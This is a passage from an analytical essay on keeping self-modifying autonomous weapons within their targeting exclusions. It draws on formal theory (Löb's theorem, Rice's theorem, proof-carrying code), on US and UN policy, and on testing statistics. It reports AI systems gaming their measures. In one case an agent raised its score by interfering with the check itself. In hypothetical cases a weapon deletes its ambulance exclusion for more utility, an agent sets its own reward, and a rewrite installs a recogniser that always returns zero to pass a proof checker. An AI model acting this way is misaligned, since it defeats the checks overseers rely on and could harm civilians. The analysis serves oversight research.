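A machine that keeps its present software may still find a better rewrite later. An accepted rewrite has therefore been proved better than waiting for any alternative, and Schmidhuber concludes that it is the best available choice, provided the axioms are consistent. But consistent axioms can still be false. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard objects that such a machine has to assume how likely different environments are, and that its proofs about the outside world are no more reliable than those assumptions.

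The proof requirement also protects only what the utility function measures, so it doesn't protect an exclusion that exists only in the ordinary code. The machine may change even the utility function, but only if the change is provably better as judged by the current one. Suppose a weapon gains 10 points for destroying a tank and loses 100 for destroying an ambulance, and its code forbids firing when the chance of an ambulance is above 1%. For a target with a 95% chance of being a tank and a 5% chance of being an ambulance, the expected gain from firing is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5 points, compared with 0 for holding fire. A proof that deleting the exclusion raises utility could be short, and if the machine found one, it would delete the exclusion.

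With a penalty of 1,000 points, firing would lose points on average whenever the chance of an ambulance exceeded about 0.99%. The exclusion would then forbid only attacks that were already unprofitable, so deleting it would gain nothing. With an infinite penalty, the weapon would never fire, because the chance of an ambulance is never exactly zero.

### Why a program cannot simply trust its successor

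In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied programs that approve the construction of very similar programs, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The most straightforward version fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

Let *T* be a formal system strong enough for arithmetic, and let *S* be a statement in its language. By Löb's theorem, if *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true", then *T* also proves *S*. So *T* cannot prove that its own proofs of *S* can be trusted unless it can also prove *S*.

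Suppose a program takes an action only if *T* proves the action is safe. One possible action is to install a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same *T*.

1. The program needs a proof in *T* that everything the successor will do is safe.
2. It cannot examine those actions one by one, because many will respond to situations that have not yet arisen. It has to argue from the successor's rule.
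3. The rule gives it "if the successor takes action *b*, then *T* proves that *b* is safe".
4. It still needs "if *T* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe", for every possible *b*.
5. If *T* proved that statement for every *b*, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove every action safe, including an attack on a hospital.

The program therefore cannot approve the successor on these grounds, even though the successor is exactly as careful as the program itself.

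A program cannot avoid step 4 by predicting a smarter successor's actions in detail, because a program that could do so would already be as smart as the successor. This argument appears in *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that hosted much of this work. Limited computing power does not remove the obstacle either, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for programs with bounded memory and time.

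Some safe rewrites also have no proof, but that is a different and milder problem. In the forum exchange *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, one participant proposed requiring a safety proof for every modification and accepting the loss of a few safe ones that lack one. Another replied that the research had started with this idea, and that the lost modifications were not why researchers worked on Löb's theorem.

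The obstacle limits how a Gödel machine can change its own reasoning. It may be simple to prove that a rewrite that speeds up navigation is beneficial, but replacing the proof searcher is harder to justify if the argument relies on the new searcher's future theorems being true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the machine cannot affirm even that its existing reasoning is sound. Schmidhuber argues that a proof that a rewrite is beneficial automatically covers all later rewrites it leads to. That is correct for any rewrite that has such a proof, but Löb's theorem suggests that fewer rewrites will have one.

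### Partial remedies

A program can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But each successor can prove less than the one before, and the chain eventually ends. A program that starts with system *T*₃ can install a successor that uses *T*₂, which can install one that uses *T*₁, which can install one that uses *T*₀, and that last program cannot approve any successor. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of proving power. Designers would have to build such a sequence specially, so it does not help a program that keeps one ordinary system.

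Other researchers change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and proposes two alternatives that avoid this. These alternatives give up some standard assumptions about what an agent that knows or believes something can conclude.

Another option is to use agents that reason with probabilities, to which the obstacle does not apply. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing this in 2013, though he did not show that such agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. A weapon's designers would have to accept a very high probability of safety instead of a proof, and small risks add up over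 many rewrites. If each of 1,000 rewrites independently had a 0.1% chance of losing the exclusion, the chance of losing it at some point would be about 63%.

The simplest remedy is to forbid the program from rewriting the part that checks proofs. This removes the need to trust a successor's reasoning in general, because the checker inspects an actual proof each time. The program can still improve everything else, but it cannot change the standard of proof its designers set.

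### When an agent has reason to keep its goals

A program that could remove an exclusion might have no reason to do so. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions still pursue it. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave an early mathematical version of the argument, for an agent that changes itself only if the change strictly increases value.

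Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined when the argument holds. In their model, each action has one part that affects the world and another that selects the agent's next policy (its rule for choosing actions) or next utility function. The agent can make any such change at any time. They conclude that this ability is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of changing itself and judges the future by its current utility function.

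They illustrate the danger with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug lets it submit a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. If each later step counts for 90% as much as the one before, a constant utility of 1 totals 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Suppose honest chess would earn an average of 0.6 per step, for a total of 6, and the modified agent would stop playing and win nothing. An agent that judged the future by the new utility function would submit the command because 10 is more than 6, while one that used its current function would keep playing because submitting the command would earn it 0.

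An agent that doesn't anticipate the effects of self-modification predicts the same future whether or not it changes its policy, so it has no reason to avoid even a disastrous change.

Hibbard showed that at least one optimal policy makes no modifications. Everitt and colleagues proved the stronger result that, for a correctly designed agent, every optimal policy is essentially non-modifying. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as replacing its code with a faster version that behaves the same way.

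The result assumes that the agent always chooses optimally, which no real weapon's software does. It also assumes that neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its utility depends on the modifications. This second assumption would fail if an enemy could read the weapon's code and surrendered only to weapons without an exclusion, because removing the exclusion would then change how the enemy behaved. Everitt and colleagues also do not count ordinary learning as self-modification, since a learning algorithm can be a single fixed policy whose responses change with experience. Their theorem therefore does not rule out the gradual loss of restrictions during training.

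Goal preservation protects whatever goal the agent already has. If the utility function rewards destroying tanks and includes nothing about ambulances, the same argument gives the agent a reason to keep that function and remove an exclusion that prevents it from destroying more tanks.

### Rice's theorem and checkers that may refuse

If the agent's motives cannot be relied on, somebody has to inspect each rewrite. Rice's theorem limits how well automatic inspection can work. It states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Behaviour here means what a program computes, not how its code is written.

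A similar argument applies to a rule that a weapon must never fire without passing its exclusion check. For any program *M*, one can write a new program that runs *M* to the end and then fires without checking. The new program breaks the rule if and only if *M* finishes. A procedure that could determine whether any given program breaks the rule could therefore also determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

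Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply this kind of reasoning to an automatic gate that accepts or rejects proposed updates. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every genuine improvement and reject every other update. The proof builds an update that runs the gate on itself and is written to perform badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The same limit applies to gates that make random choices, even if they are allowed to err up to a third of the time. Keeping the gate secret may stop an attacker from constructing such an update, but the update still exists.

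These theorems concern gates that must accept every good update and reject every bad one. Avoiding only one kind of error is trivial, since a gate can reject everything or accept everything. A more useful gate accepts an update only if it comes with a valid proof. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate never accepts a non-improvement, provided its proof system is sound, but misses infinitely many real improvements. Missed improvements don't threaten an exclusion, because the old software stays in place, but the delay may be dangerous for an army that needs an urgent repair.

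Schmidhuber adds that the infinite range of cases in Rice's theorem matters little to a machine with a limited lifetime. This is right in principle, since a finite computer has a finite number of states, but it has far too many for an inspector to check each one.

### A worked example of proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee developed a practical gate of this kind in the 1990s. Their *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) addresses an operating system that has to run code from an untrusted source. The system publishes a safety policy, and the supplier attaches a formal proof that the code obeys it. The system checks the proof before it runs the code, and does not need cryptography or a trusted third party. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) presents the general method, with several case studies.

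In a self-modifying weapon, the targeting software would be the untrusted supplier and a fixed checker would be the host. Suppose the policy has one rule, that the release command is unreachable unless the exclusion check has passed. Passing means that *d*, the measured distance in metres from the aiming point to the nearest protected position, is at least 500. The original program is:

1. Set *ok* to 0.
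2. Measure *d*.
3. If *d* is at least 500, set *ok* to 1.
4. If *ok* is 0, go to step 6.
5. Release the weapon.
6. Stop.

The checker first works backwards from the release command to determine what must be proved. Just before step 5, *d* must be at least 500. Just before step 4, *d* must be at least 500 or *ok* must be 0, because the program skips the release if *ok* is 0. The same condition is enough just before step 3. If *d* is at least 500, the condition holds whatever step 3 does to *ok*, and if *d* is less, step 3 leaves *ok* unchanged. Step 2 could produce any distance, so *ok* must be 0 before it, which step 1 ensures. The supplier's proof only has to set out this argument in the checker's formal logic.

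Now suppose the targeting software proposes to replace the program. The table gives three rewrites.

| Proposed program | What the supplier must prove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Measure *d*. If it is below 500, stop. Otherwise release. | If *d* is not below 500, it is at least 500. | The proof is one line, and the checker accepts. |
| Measure *d*. If it is below 500 and the target score is below 99, stop. Otherwise release. | If *d* is not below 500, or the score is at least 99, then *d* is at least 500. | This is false when *d* is 300 and the score is 99, so no valid proof exists and the checker rejects. |
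| Search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If the search finds one, release. | The search never finds one. | The checker rejects unless the supplier can prove Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. |

If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the third program never fires and is safe, but the checker still rejects it if it comes without a proof. Rice's theorem makes some errors unavoidable, and rejecting a safe program is the harmless kind.

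The checker works out the statement to be proved from the code it has received, so the supplier cannot cheat by attaching a proof about some other program. It then goes through the proof line by line. Finding a proof may take a long search, but untrusted software can do it because checking the result is mechanical. Users have to trust only the policy, the program that derives the statement, the proof checker and the hardware.

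For each loop in the program, the supplier has to state a condition that remains true after every pass. If the loop compares the aiming point with 200 protected positions in turn, the condition might be "every position examined so far is at least 500 metres away". The checker verifies that the condition holds before the loop starts and that each pass preserves it, so when the loop ends, the condition covers all 200 positions.

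If the original program obeys the rule and new code can enter only through the checker, every later version will obey the rule too, however many rewrites there are. Designers would have to block all other routes for new code by isolating the checker's memory, as the Little Bird's engineers did for the geofence. Unlike a Gödel machine, the checker does not test whether a rewrite is beneficial, so a version that could no longer find tanks would pass as long as it never fired without the check.

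### Test scores in place of proofs

Most current work on self-improving software does not require a proof before each change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that in practice nobody can prove whether most changes to an AI system will be beneficial. For example, another tool may help a programming agent or confuse it, depending on its language model's training. Their system therefore tries each change and measures the result.

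The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with one programming agent, which consists of a language model that never changes and the code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examines the record of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, whatever its score.

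Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The system did better than both a version whose agents did not improve the modification process and a version that always built on the latest agent. The developers also reported that an agent raised its score on one check by interfering with the check.

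Choosing versions by test score can miss a rare fault. Suppose a rewritten weapon attacks one in every 1,000 protected sites. A test with 200 protected sites has only about an 18% chance of revealing the fault. If the fault also lets the weapon destroy more targets, selection by score will favour the faulty version. A version that had lost its exclusion could also stay in the archive and produce descendants as long as it could edit code.

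Agents in the 2025 system could not change how it chose parents or kept the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit their own procedure for making modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. If a weapon did this, people would have no pause between missions in which to test the new version.

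### Test scores that rise as performance falls

Moser and colleagues show that a gate can be made reliable again if it runs each candidate for a fixed time and considers only a fixed number of candidates. It can then find an improvement whenever one is among them. The self-defeating update no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself and could not finish within the time limit. However, the gate's results are reliable only for the score it measures.

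In the example, a program faces several tasks, and the test counts an answer only if it arrives before a time limit. In a version with six tasks, the program starts by answering all six correctly but too slowly to score. Each update makes one answer fast enough to score and makes another wrong. This happens without an attacker or self-reference.

| Version | Fast and correct | Slow but correct | Wrong | Test score | True score |
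|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every update, even though half the correct answers are lost. If the tasks were to recognise six kinds of protected site, and the weapon held fire until its check had finished, the slow answers would have protected those sites as well as fast ones. Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation from time to time with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. They also published their main theorems in a form that Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, can verify, but the example with falling performance is not among the theorems they list as formalised.

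A proof checker could reject any rewrite not proven to preserve the exclusion, and a test of general performance could then be used to choose among the rest. A misleading test could make the weapon less useful, but it could not remove the rule that the checker enforces.

### What a fixed checker can express

A checker can enforce rules about a program's own commands and data. For example, it can require that the program never releases more than four munitions, writes to protected memory, or fires after a set clock time. Each rule has an exact meaning inside the computer, so a proof can cover every possible run.

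The link with the outside world is weaker because, in the worked example, the proof concerns the stored value *d*, not the real distance. A rewrite could measure *d*, wait ten seconds and then release the weapon, and its proof would still be valid. At 60 metres per second, the aiming point could have moved 600 metres by then. The policy would need another condition, for example that the measurement is at most half a second old, and a threshold of 530 metres to allow for movement during that time. The accuracy of the measurement would still be an assumption.

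A rule about ambulances is harder to write. The policy could require the recogniser to give every target an ambulance score below some limit before release. But if the targeting software may replace the recogniser, it could install one that always returns zero and still have a valid proof that the program consults it. Designers could prevent this by naming a fixed version in the policy, but that version would still make mistakes and would become outdated.

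Proportionality is as difficult for a checker as for Arkin's governor, because both can only enforce limits on civilian harm that people have set beforehand.

The policy also covers only the outputs it mentions. A policy about the release command would not stop a rewritten program from steering an unarmed drone into a crowd, or from sending an ambulance's position to another weapon that has no exclusion. The policy's writers must anticipate such routes, because the checker will accept any rewrite that uses a route they left out.

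## The United States rule that changed weapons be tested again

A proof can cover only properties written in formal logic, so developers have to check most changes to a weapon by testing. In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires such tests. The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive is a policy rather than a law, so the department's leaders can rewrite it.

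### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text, defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does. A weapon sent to find any tank of a given model counts as autonomous, because its operator has chosen a type of target rather than a particular tank or formation.

Developers must verify the hardware and software, and test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must stop or request more input from the operator. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had required the limit on time but not the one on area.

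Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks, presumably including Phalanx, are exempt from these approvals but not from the testing rules. The deputy secretary can waive the approvals when there is an urgent military need, but that waiver does not cover the testing rules.

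The directive's best-known requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

### Which changes trigger new tests

The directive requires that "any further changes to the system" after a weapon's initial operational tests undergo appropriate verification and testing, to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. It does not list those features, but an exclusion for ambulances would presumably be one.

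The Congressional Research Service (2026) says that a change to a weapon's "operating state", for example through machine learning, would require new tests. The Service added the example itself, as neither version of the testing rules mentions machine learning. The 2023 directive defines an operating state as a variable or vector reflecting the system's status. A drone's states might be searching, tracking, attacking and returning. Retraining could make the drone label ambulances as trucks without adding a state or changing the possible transitions between states, so a tester who looked only for new states would miss the fault.

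The broader phrase "any further changes" covers retraining between missions, but it is less clear whether it covers learning during a mission. If every adjustment to the weights counts as a change, the drone would have to land for tests each time, effectively banning learning in use. A developer could argue that nothing has changed, since the testers had already approved the learning procedure. Article 36 foresaw the same argument about legal reviews, and the directive does not settle it.

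The revision also gave testers more discretion. The 2012 version required a regression test, which reruns old tests on new software to find anything that has stopped working. The 2023 version calls for the department's best available methods, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides what further tests a new operating state needs. It also requires tests to confirm that the weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", so developers must make the weapon easy to change as well as test the changes.

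In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original policy in 2012, calls the revision the first major update since then. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the revision did not radically change the policy. That seems right about testing after changes, since the revision kept the basic duty to retest changed weapons.

### Where the policy stood in December 2026

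The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump in June, required the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed by the end of September, but no public report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December. The 2023 text is therefore the latest known version, though the department may have issued an update without publicity.

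The memorandum also requires that AI systems be tested, and that contracts or other means stop companies from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval. That would protect an exclusion from a supplier's unannounced update, but not from an update that officials had approved.

In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) put much more weight on speed. The strategy calls for removing "blockers" to test and evaluation, which could mean getting weapons through their tests faster or testing them less. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. This appears to include the requirements of Directive 3000.09, although no waiver of it is publicly known.

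Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed that this memo had "apparently removed" the human-judgement requirement. The published memo does not support the claim, because it neither mentions nor cancels the requirement or the directive. The president's order in June to update the directive also implies that it was still in force. However, the memo has a classified annex and orders officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy, so the organisation had reason to worry about the requirement's future.

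The department's position, as an official told Bloomberg, is that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. NDTV carried the Bloomberg report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The official's statement describes more human control than the directive requires, since the directive allows autonomous weapons once the right people have approved them. The same report describes a targeting doctrine, revised in April, that envisages AI starting actions while people monitor it and accepts that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The statement and the doctrine can both be accurate, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine concerns the future.

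A separate software policy took effect on 8 September. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. A weapon that rewrote its own exclusion in flight would seem to break this rule. But the policy is aimed at development teams, and it is unclear whether it covers weights that a network adjusts by learning.

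The directive requires the armed services to watch for changes in a weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests, but some evidence suggests that this monitoring is weaker in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Three of the ten project officials in the survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their AI systems after deployment. The ten projects were not all weapons, and some were at an early stage, so the survey gives only a rough idea of how well the services follow the directive.

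### How many clean tests are enough

The directive asks for "sufficient confidence" but sets no maximum failure rate. Suppose an army wants to show that a drone attacks fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the ambulances it meets. Let *p* be the chance that it attacks an ambulance in one encounter, and suppose that testers stage *n* independent encounters. The chance that the drone spares every ambulance is

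(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which the chance of no failures in *n* encounters, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is 5%. At any higher rate, a clean record would be even less likely. For small *p*, this chance is close to *e* to the power −*pn*, and *e* to the power −3 is about 5%. So *pn* is about 3, and the bound is about 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 encounters without an attack.

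A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need about 47,000 encounters. Developers who find a failure will usually try to fix it, and the fix produces a new version with no test record of its own.

The encounters also have to be independent. If the 30,000 encounters are pictures of only 300 ambulances, and the drone classifies all 100 pictures of each ambulance correctly or all of them incorrectly, the testers have run only 300 independent trials. The bound is then 1%, a hundred times higher than it would be for 30,000 independent encounters.

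If every change to the recogniser restarts the count of test encounters, the time between changes limits what testers can show. The table assumes 100 independent encounters a day, all without error.

| Interval between changes | Encounters with one version | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 7 days | 700 | about 1 in 230 |
| 30 days | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
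| 300 days | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

An army that updates the recogniser every week and tests at this pace will never show a rate below about 1 in 230, however long the programme runs. The actual rate may be much lower, but the testers have no statistical evidence of that from the version in use.

### When old evidence still counts

Trials run before an update test only the earlier version of the recogniser. In the troop carrier example, 30,000 clean encounters before retraining would not have shown that the new version would attack a marked ambulance. That update changed a single weight, so developers cannot count those encounters as tests of the new version just because an update is small.

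Developers can make the new count much cheaper by saving the images from the old trials and running the new version on them, perhaps overnight. This tests recognition but not flight, and the images show only the places and vehicles in the original trials. Developers must also keep those images out of training, and be careful about using them to choose between versions. Suppose 20 candidate versions each attack 1 in 10,000 ambulances, and each fails on different pictures. Each has about a 5% chance of passing 30,000 pictures without an error, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass. If the developers field that version and report only its clean result, the report will be misleading.

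Earlier test results for an isolated exclusion can still apply after other parts of the weapon change. Suppose developers retrain the recogniser but leave the isolated 500-metre monitor from the earlier example unchanged, along with its position sensor and its connection to the weapon release. The testers need only confirm that the update has not created a way to bypass the monitor, delayed it or altered its inputs, without repeating thousands of trials near protected positions. The directive's requirement for "appropriate" tests allows this.

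Earlier test results are less reliable for a monitor with its own frozen recogniser. Its weights may be unchanged, but the new targeting software may propose attacks on different objects, such as ambulances seen from behind or in poor light. If the earlier trials included few such cases, the old failure rate may not hold. For an exclusion inside the retrained network, none of the earlier trials count unless a formal certificate covers the new weights.

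### What simulated trials can prove

The directive encourages automated tools such as modelling and simulation where feasible. A computer could run a million simulated encounters in the time a test range needs for a few dozen. With no failures, the formula would give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate, but only for the simulated encounters.

If 1% of the drone's real encounters with ambulances include something the simulator leaves out, such as dust over a red cross, and the drone attacks in half of these, it will attack in at least 1 in 200 real encounters. A billion more trials in the same simulator would not reveal the fault.

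Testers can check a simulator by staging real encounters and comparing the results. If they stage 300 and the drone spares every ambulance, as the simulator predicted, they still cannot exclude a real failure rate of about 1%. To show that the rate is as low as 1 in 10,000, they need some other reason to trust the simulator. They may have one for a geographic exclusion, because engineers understand how an aircraft turns and brakes and have measured it many times. It is much harder to be sure that a simulator includes everything that affects how a trained network classifies an ambulance.

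Simulation is still useful for finding faults. If a drone attacks a simulated ambulance at dusk, testers can stage the same scene on a range. If the drone fails there too, that is evidence of a fault, even if nobody knows how well the simulator represents the rest of the world.

### Frozen software, approved ranges and regression tests

The simplest way to keep test results relevant is to freeze the software before each mission. Start-up checks can then confirm that the weapon is running the version people tested. Developers would also have to freeze any notes the system keeps, since these can change its behaviour too. Even with frozen software, a failure rate measured in summer may be wrong in snow, so an army still has to monitor conditions. A frozen drone also cannot adjust to a new decoy until it returns and people update it, and if it is a munition that flies only once, the update can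 help only later ones.

Officials can also approve a range of updates in advance. The 2023 directive has a limited version of this for senior approvals. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, intended target sets or certain other features differ so substantially that they fall outside what the officials approved. Changes within the approved scope need no new senior review, but they still need testing. Each modified version is compared with the approved weapon rather than the previous version, so a series of small updates should not escape review, provided somebody tracks the total change. However, the directive gives no measure of a substantial difference.

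A numerical range is easiest to approve when one setting is the worst case. Suppose a drone attacks only when its target score reaches a threshold, and testers find no attacks on ambulances with the threshold at 90%. Raising it to 95% can only remove attacks, if nothing else changes. Officials could therefore approve any value from 90% to 99% after tests at 90% alone. Additions to a no-strike list work similarly. A neural network's weights have no such obvious worst case, so an approval for "retraining on new vehicles" is much harder to back with evidence.

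Some recent rules for other equipment reuse earlier approvals more freely. On 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials must weigh the risk of delay and use each other's test results. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk", according to the department's release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. (Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.) Restricting repeat reviews avoids pointless work when a weapon is unchanged, but if its recogniser has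 been retrained, officials may not know whether the change creates a new risk until they have done the review.

Automated regression tests are the fastest of these methods. A computer can run them on every new version and reject any that attacks something the old version spared. In the troop carrier example, even one picture of the marked ambulance would have exposed the fault. But the tests find only failures that their collection of pictures covers, so they can miss a rare fault. Developers can add pictures after every failure, which makes a repeat less likely but is less help against new mistakes.

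These methods work well together. An army could freeze the software during missions, run regression tests on every update, and require fresh trials for any change to the recogniser. It could quickly approve changes that can only reduce the attacks the weapon would make.

### The case for rapid updates

Armed forces want rapid updates because a recogniser becomes less useful when the enemy changes its vehicles, camouflage or decoys. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that Hegseth drew this lesson from Ukraine when he proposed the command on 30 September. He argued that winning wars depends on the ability to adapt rather than on one type of drone. Under a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the command should begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. The Department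 of War strategy calls for updates "faster than the enemy can adapt" and accepts imperfect alignment as the smaller risk.

Delay can also harm civilians. Suppose the drone in use attacks 1 in 500 ambulances, and the fleet meets 10,000 of them over 300 days. If developers have a fix but spend those 300 days completing 30,000 clean trials, the old version will attack about 20 ambulances. If they release the fix after 30 days and 3,000 clean trials, the old version will attack about 2, and the new one will attack no more than about 9 in the remaining 270 days if its failure rate is within the 1-in-1,000 bound. Waiting to meet the stricter standard would therefore probably lead to more deaths. The directive allows for this problem by requiring officials to check, before fielding a weapon, that people can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

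This argument works best for an update that repairs an exclusion. Most updates will probably be designed to find more targets, and we have no reason to expect those to spare more ambulances. They may spare fewer, as in the troop carrier example. The army in the calculation also has a third choice, which is to keep the faulty drones away from places where they are likely to encounter ambulances until the tests are finished. It would hit fewer targets but spare the ambulances.

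Rapid updates can also spread mistakes quickly. If an army sends a faulty update to 5,000 drones overnight, all of them will have the same fault by morning. The army could send the update to 50 drones first and wait, but rare faults would take a long time to appear in so small a group, and each one might appear as an attack on a real ambulance.

Much of the conflict between fast updates and thorough testing comes from putting the exclusion and the recogniser in the same network. A separate monitor that enforces the exclusion by position avoids this conflict. But only a recogniser can identify an ambulance on an unplanned route, so in that case an army has to choose between frequent updates and strong evidence from testing, unless it can test far more than 100 encounters a day.

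## The United Nations draft on who may change a weapon's mission

The United States directive covers only US weapons, and US leaders can rewrite it. A rule agreed between states would be harder to abandon, and governments have been discussing one in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, and its protocols restrict particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts drafted "elements" that a future agreement on lethal autonomous weapons could contain. One element limits the changes a weapon may make to its own mission parameters, such as its target types or area of operation. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block any provision.

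### Early proposals from China and France

In 2022 China gave the group a working paper that proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It defined these as weapons that are lethal, act without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and evolve. By "evolve", China meant that the weapons learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expected.

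A weapon needed all five characteristics to fall into this category, so the category was very small. A drone that taught itself to attack buses would have been outside it if the drone had a working stop command. Few armies would want a weapon that met the whole description, so they would have given up little under the ban.

The French defence ministry's ethics committee had taken a different approach in 2021. It opposed fully autonomous weapons, which it described as able to change their own operating rules, especially those on attacking targets, outside the framework people had set. This test depends on what the weapon changed, so a drone that widened its own search area would fail even if everybody could have predicted it. The Geneva clause is closer to the French approach than to the Chinese one.

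### The December 2025 text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, revised a working draft between rounds of talks. Under the 18 December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" change its own mission parameters, for example through machine learning during use, unless a human intervenes. The text does not define mission parameters. The best guide to their meaning is the preceding measure, under which states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements.

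The clause covers only changes that the system itself makes. A separate paragraph covers changes that people make, such as retraining between missions. Under that paragraph, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

Suppose a commander authorises a drone to attack tanks in one valley for two hours. The drone meets smoke and flies round it. If it stays in the valley and finishes on time, none of the listed limits has changed, so the clause almost certainly allows the new route. A detour through the next valley would change the geographical scope. A detour inside the valley could also matter if it took the drone over a crowded road, where it would examine many more civilian vehicles. The commander could have excluded that road from the area beforehand, though.

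A lower recognition threshold is harder to classify. Suppose the valley holds 10 tanks and 990 other objects, and the drone starts with 9 correct matches and about 10 wrong ones, as in the earlier tank example. During the flight, its software lowers the score required for a match. The drone now detects 95% of the tanks but wrongly flags 3% of the other objects, giving between 9 and 10 correct matches and about 30 wrong ones. (These rates are invented.) The number of wrong matches has tripled, although the commander's target type, valley and two-hour limit have not changed. The threshold is arguably a mission parameter if the commander chose it, but if a developer set it at the factory, a state could argue that the clause does not apply to it.

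The clause applies most clearly when the drone adds a new target class, such as fuel lorries, because that changes the types of targets and so requires a person to intervene. But the drone could also come to attack fuel lorries without changing its list. If its recogniser keeps learning in flight and starts to label fuel lorries as tanks, the drone still attacks only what it labels a tank. The reference to machine learning suggests that the clause is meant to cover this case, but on a literal reading the parameter is the word "tank", which has not changed. A stronger clause would also bar the weapon from changing the recogniser, which determines what it treats as a tank.

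The word "significantly" is also a problem, because the text sets no baseline for comparison. A series of small changes could fall outside the clause unless states compared the current settings with the ones a person last approved, much as a modified weapon is compared with the approved one under the American directive.

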